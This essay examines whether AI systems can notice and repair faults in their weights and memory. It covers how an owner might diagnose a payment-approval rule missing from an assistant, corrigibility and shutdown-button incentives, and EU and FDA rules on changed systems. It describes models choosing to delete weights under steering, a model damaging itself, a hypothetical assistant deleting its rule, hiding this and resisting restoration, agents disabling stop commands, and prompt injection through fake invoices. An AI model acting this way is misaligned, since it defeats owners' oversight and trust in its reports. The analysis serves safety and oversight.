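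A model's report of damage can be useful even if the model doesn't understand the damage, but a report that any disturbance could trigger doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which changes one internal component and asks the model what changed. For comparison, the test also includes sham trials and random disturbances that affect later processing as much as the real change does. A model gets credit only if its report contains information about the particular change.

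### Noticing a problem and blaming the wrong thing

According to Lederman and Mahowald, models can detect that something happened without reliably identifying what, and they often guess a common word. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while they were writing. All 19 registered the change internally, in that they assigned the altered text a lower probability. Most answers went off course, and in other cases the model corrected the text without comment, but almost none of the models reported tampering. Those that mentioned a problem attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. The altered words were visible in the text, so a hidden fault in the weights would presumably be harder to identify.

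Models can also mistake someone else's interference for their own intention. Lindsey put the word "bread" into an answer by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also planted the pattern for bread in the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. A model might likewise mistake a fault for its own decision if the fault disturbed its activity before it affected the answer.

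Some internal changes alter what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) discusses an earlier study of a pattern associated with harm to the model. With this pattern added, fine-tuned models chose a button described as deleting a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 50 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without it. In the newer paper, models that were asked what had changed did not report the state.

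These disturbances are all temporary, but corrupted weights last. Training also makes lasting changes to weights, and models can describe the results to some extent. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, which they did better than other models trained on the same data. They also adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Betley and colleagues claim in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned.

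A model that knows it has a trait may still not know that the trait is new. For example, it could correctly call itself reckless without knowing that it was cautious last week. To recognise damage, it needs some record of how it used to work or ought to work, just as an agent needs a record to discover that it has lost a rule from its context.

### Correcting the output and correcting the fault

A language model can sometimes correct its answer while its internal activity is still being disturbed. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by altering their activity as they wrote. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the topic in 3.8 per cent of cases, and smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 internal features apparently involved in this behaviour reduced the rate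 of repeated attempts to answer by 25 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful interference from a helpful correction by its developers, so it may resist both.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could repair the weights themselves. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes a programming session in which each could read and edit its weights, test the edited version on mathematics problems and inspect its internal activity. They blocked all ordinary training methods. In one task, each model tried to improve its own intact weights. In another, it tried to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The table gives the share of new problems solved before and after each edit.

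| Size (billions of weights) | Own intact weights | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no edit | no edit |
| 4 | withdrew its edits | 0% → 0% |
| 9 | 47.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 27 | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0% → 33.0% |

The 9-billion-parameter model deliberately edited a working version of itself and ruined it. It had tested its changes only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a loss. The largest model did better in later sessions, when the researchers checked each edit on held-out problems before the model decided whether to submit it. It withdrew in five of eight sessions, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

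The largest model first guessed that the damaged copy's fault lay in its earliest layers. When edits there failed, it compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for one matrix in layer 30 and no more than about 162 for any other. The model then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which restored more than half of the undamaged model's accuracy of 58.5 per cent.

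When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the faulty matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0 per cent. The model had found the right cause and corrected it, but its 19 unnecessary changes had done new damage, lowering accuracy by 22 points.

The model that did the reasoning was undamaged and was repairing a damaged copy. This is closer to a healthy physician treating a twin than to a sick physician treating themself, which is the comparison Fan and colleagues make. The model also didn't have to detect the fault, since the researchers told it that some values were corrupted and that the copy's answers were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can locate and correct a glaring fault in weights like its own, though the evidence comes from only one repair session for each model size.

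A copy that solved no problems could hardly have searched for the fault on its own. Weaker noise did not break the largest model, and Fan and colleagues suggest varying the damage in future tests. In the hardest case, a fault would impair a model's reasoning but leave it able to look for the fault, and nobody would tell the model that it had one.

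## What the distinction changes for the people who oversee a system

An owner can't count on a system to notice its own faults, so owners usually test for them. But a test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. Suppose an owner tries an assistant on 200 tasks on Monday, finds that it always asks before spending money, and lets it pay the company's invoices. If its memory file changes on Wednesday, Monday's results may no longer hold, whether the assistant rewrote the file on purpose or a faulty program garbled it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues more generally that tests, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) mostly certify a system as it was at one moment.

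Some test results remain valid after a change. If the assistant has only updated a supplier's address, it will probably still ask before spending money. To decide which tests to repeat, the owner needs to know what changed, but not why.

Why a system deleted a rule affects what it will do next. An accidental deletion may recur until someone removes its cause. But a system that deleted the rule to be free of it has a reason to delete it again by another route, to leave the deletion out of its reports, and to resist when the owner puts the rule back.

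### A missing approval rule

Suppose an assistant's memory file contains the rule "Ask before any payment over $500". The owner later finds two unapproved $900 payments and sees that the rule is gone. Only the assistant can edit the file, so it must have removed the rule. It may have lost the rule by accident, for example while shortening its notes, or deleted it to stop asking.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The owner starts with a 5 per cent probability that the removal was deliberate, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by

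P(evidence | deliberate) / P(evidence | accidental).

| Evidence | Chance if accidental | Chance if deliberate | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 5% |
| The log shows an edit that removed only this line | 5% | 60% | 12 | 39% |
| The edit came minutes after the owner refused a payment | 10% | 40% | 4 | 72% |
| The rule had been slowing the assistant down | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 79% |
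| The assistant's daily report did not mention the edit | 70% | 90% | 1.3 | 83% |

The log is the most important evidence because a bad summary or a careless overwrite would usually remove other text too. Asking who benefits is less informative than in a human crime, because accidents also tend to remove the rules that slow an agent down. Salle and colleagues found that summaries are especially prone to drop instructions about how to work.

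The assistant's silence is weak evidence as well, since an assistant that lost the rule without noticing has nothing to report. A report would be stronger evidence. On the table's figures, an assistant would report an accidental loss 30 per cent of the time and a deliberate one 10 per cent of the time, so a report would lower the probability that the loss was deliberate from 79 to 56 per cent.

Suppose instead that the log shows the assistant replaced the whole file with a shorter version that lacked 40 lines. The owner might expect this in 60 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of deliberate removals. Such a large loss would almost certainly include some rule that slowed the assistant down, so the absence of such a rule no longer helps the owner tell the two apart. With the same timing and silence, the probability of deliberate removal is only about 4 per cent.

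These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the owner's initial probability is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 20, the final probability is 8.5 per cent rather than 83 per cent. The calculation also treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but a refused payment might prompt the assistant to tidy its notes on payments, which would make an accident more likely at that moment. If the chance that an accident would happen at that moment is 30 per cent rather than 10 per cent, the final probability falls from 83 to 62 per cent.

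An outsider could also have caused the deletion without access to the file. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how attackers can hide instructions in emails, web pages or documents that an agent reads and stores. An instruction in a fake invoice could lead the assistant to delete the rule deliberately, but for the attacker's purpose. The owner should therefore check what the assistant read before it made the edit.

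### What to do first, and what depends on the answer

Whatever the cause, the owner should first cut off the assistant's access to payments and then copy the records. According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an owner who stops the assistant by restarting the machine may erase the best evidence. For the same reason, a missing log is poor evidence that the assistant concealed something. IMDA recommends sending the logs to a permanent folder.

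The next step is to roll the system back to a state the owner knows was good. IMDA advises owners to expect to do this, by restoring a disk image or rebuilding the machine from a clean copy, after any anomalous behaviour. The owner may also have to restore long-term memory and connected services, because a clean machine that reads a corrupted memory will soon have the same problem. Rollback won't recover the two payments, and it may restore whatever caused the rule to disappear.

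The remaining steps depend on the diagnosis. After an accident, the owner repairs the process, for instance by pinning the rule so that summaries can't drop it, or by stopping the assistant from overwriting whole files. After a deliberate deletion, the assistant still has its reason to remove the rule, so the owner has to do more than restore it. The owner has to stop trusting the assistant's goals, which means taking away its permission to edit its own rules, checking its reports against other records and looking for further edits. The owner should also suspend other assistants that run on the same model and instructions. Rerunning the episode with one outcome already guaranteed, as in the tests of intention by Ward and colleagues, could strengthen the diagnosis, but the owner should take the first precautions without waiting for the result.

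If the assistant shortened its notes to save space and predicted that this would remove the rule, the loss was a foreseen side effect. The assistant did not want to escape the rule, so it has little reason to hide what it did. But it gave the rule too little weight, and it will probably drop other rules when space runs short. A better summary may not solve this problem, so the owner should also take away the assistant's authority to decide which rules to keep.

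An owner doesn't have to be sure that a deletion was deliberate before responding as if it was. Suppose that treating a deliberate deletion as an accident costs 100 units on average, while treating an accident as deliberate costs 5. If p is the probability that the deletion was deliberate, the stronger response is better when

100p > 5(1 − p),

or when p is above about 4.8 per cent. By this standard, the single-line edit calls for the stronger response even if the owner started at 1 in 1,000. The loss of 40 lines falls just short.

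The owner can also make the payment limit independent of the assistant's memory. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. If the bank rejects any payment over $500 without the owner's confirmation, the limit holds even if the rule drops out of the assistant's memory. IMDA likewise recommends keeping off switches, network limits and logs in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or change. It also advises owners to test whether the approval step still works during a long task and what the agent does when a person refuses approval.

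### A duty to repair or report

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
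4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The third requirement applies to accidental damage as much as to sabotage. If a corrigible assistant discovers that its approval rule has disappeared, it restores the rule or tells the owner, even if it did not cause the loss. An agent that only avoids attacking its safety measures would not meet this requirement.

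An agent that can repair itself can also undo authorised changes. Suppose the owner deletes the approval rule because the bank now enforces the limit. The assistant compares the file with an old copy, finds the line missing and puts it back. The file doesn't show why the line was removed, so an assistant that treats its earlier state as the healthy one will reverse every correction the owner makes, even if it has no desire to keep its goals.

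Reporting is safer than repair because a needless report takes only a moment of the owner's attention. The assistant could also behave as if the rule still applied until the owner replies, without editing the file. To repair the file automatically, the assistant needs a record of authorised changes that it can't alter. Some safety measures can't wait for a reply. If an emergency stop has failed on a moving machine, the assistant should probably halt the machine first and report afterwards.

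Soares and colleagues also show that it is hard to give an agent a reason to look after its own safety measures. They study an agent with a shutdown button and two scores. U_N measures how well the agent does its normal job, and U_S measures how well it shuts down after someone presses the button. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed.

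One proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a correction to the shutdown score. For an action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a].

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that it also won't accept even the smallest loss in its normal job to keep the shutdown working. They illustrate this with an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The following numbers are invented.

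| | Machine with a stop command | Machine without one |
|---|---|---|
| Job score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the machine without a stop command because doing so gains 1 point and the correction cancels the loss of 1,000. It would also refuse to spend 1 point repairing a broken button, so it fails the third requirement as well as the fourth.

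The same agent might arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction is based on those unpressed cases, so the agent now expects 10 points and builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

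In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements for the shutdown button. They also did not think it would work to tell an agent to preserve shutdown above everything else, since it might use large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that people could still shut it down. A duty to repair safety measures has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much of its normal work an agent should give up to make repairs.

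### Whether staying correctable is what matters

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* focuses less on what an agent wants. It calls a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of changes that its controls permit, the agent can still take in new corrections and apply them beyond the examples it was given. An agent can lose this ability without resisting anyone. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might repeatedly reduce the weight of the corrections because they lower its reward. It could still do well on its usual tests while each new correction had less effect.

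This standard handles some cases better than a test of intention, because if a model can no longer learn from its owner's corrections, the owner has the same problem whether the model caused this deliberately or by accident. It also identifies damage that current performance doesn't reveal. The paper proposes giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections didn't cover.

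The paper's own experiment gives little evidence that the damage occurs in practice. The experiment compared a simple classifier trained up to a fixed limit with another trained well past it. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. After the same small set of corrections, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The difference of 0.06 points is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. The experiment should be treated as a toy illustration, which is how the paper presents it.

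The argument is limited because an agent can stay correctable and still do serious harm before anyone corrects it. An assistant that lost the approval rule by accident is fully teachable, since it will obey the rule again as soon as the owner restores it, but it has already made two payments without approval. The paper therefore requires acceptable behaviour now as well as correctability later.

An assistant that deleted the rule on purpose might also pass a test of teachability. It could understand the restored rule and apply it correctly to new cases, then delete it again a week later. The paper's definition concerns whether an agent can take in a correction, but an owner also needs the correction to last. Intention still matters because it helps predict whether the agent will keep to a correction when nobody is checking. A better test would be to correct the agent, let it work for a while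 under outside monitoring, and then check both its behaviour and its files.

A model's loss of teachability need not be permanent. If the owner kept a copy from before the model became hard to teach, they can roll back to it and train it differently. This works only if somebody notices the loss in time, the old copy is still good enough to use, and the agent has no access to it. The paper similarly requires that an agent be unable to rewrite any gate that checks its changes, because otherwise the agent could optimise the gate too.

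Correctability is a good standard for deciding which changes an owner should never permit. It can't replace a diagnosis, because an agent that can learn may still be unwilling to keep what it has learned.

### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers also have to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, and a provider must show in a conformity assessment that its system meets them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Such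 a modification makes the system legally new, so it needs a new assessment.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes in how such a system works are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in that assessment. A provider can therefore choose how broad a range of future changes to include from the start.

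Suppose a recruitment assistant has a rule that a person must review every rejection, and the rule disappears from its memory. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the provider had not planned for the change, it would probably count as a substantial modification, whether the rule was left out of a summary or the assistant deleted it. The definition refers to the provider's foresight, not to the system's own predictions or purposes.

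This test works less well when a system's role changes without anyone clearly deciding to change it. Schnurr describes a general-purpose assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then begins to contribute to high-risk work although nobody deployed it for that purpose. The Act's rules are written for cases where somebody changed the intended purpose, so it is unclear who is responsible. A change that is not a substantial modification can also cause problems in a connected system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's program for scoring surgical risk receives a planned update, and a second program that uses those scores to set its alarms may then work worse although nobody has changed it.

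The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is an open question whether a change that a system makes to itself could count as a design change. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to Schnurr.

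The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for harm from defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within their control. According to the directive's preamble, continuous learning can itself produce a substantial modification, in which case the product counts as newly put on the market when the change occurs.

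In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since 2022, federal law has allowed makers to seek approval for a predetermined change control plan. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan may need one. The FDA can also require the maker to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan, which resembles the duty to report in *Corrigibility*.

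| | Does the system's intention matter? | Whose foresight matters? | Does authorisation matter? | Which effects matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | The provider's, in the first assessment | Indirectly, because the assessment covers planned changes | Effects on compliance or intended purpose |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Nobody's in general, though a manufacturer may have a defence if science could not have revealed the defect | No, but the manufacturer's control does | Harm from a lack of expected safety |
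| FDA change control plans | No | The maker's, in the plan | Yes, the FDA must authorise the plan | Effects on safety, effectiveness and intended use |

These rules reasonably ignore the system's intention, since an unsafe device endangers a patient in the same way whatever caused the change. A regulator can also check a written plan much more easily than a machine's reasons.

An owner can draw up a small change control plan for an assistant. For the assistant that pays invoices, the plan might permit new notes about suppliers and new tools that have passed a test, but forbid any change to the approval rules. A program that the assistant can't reach could then compare the assistant's files with the plan every night, undo any forbidden changes and tell the owner. To remove an approval rule, the owner would change the plan first so that the program doesn't put the rule back.
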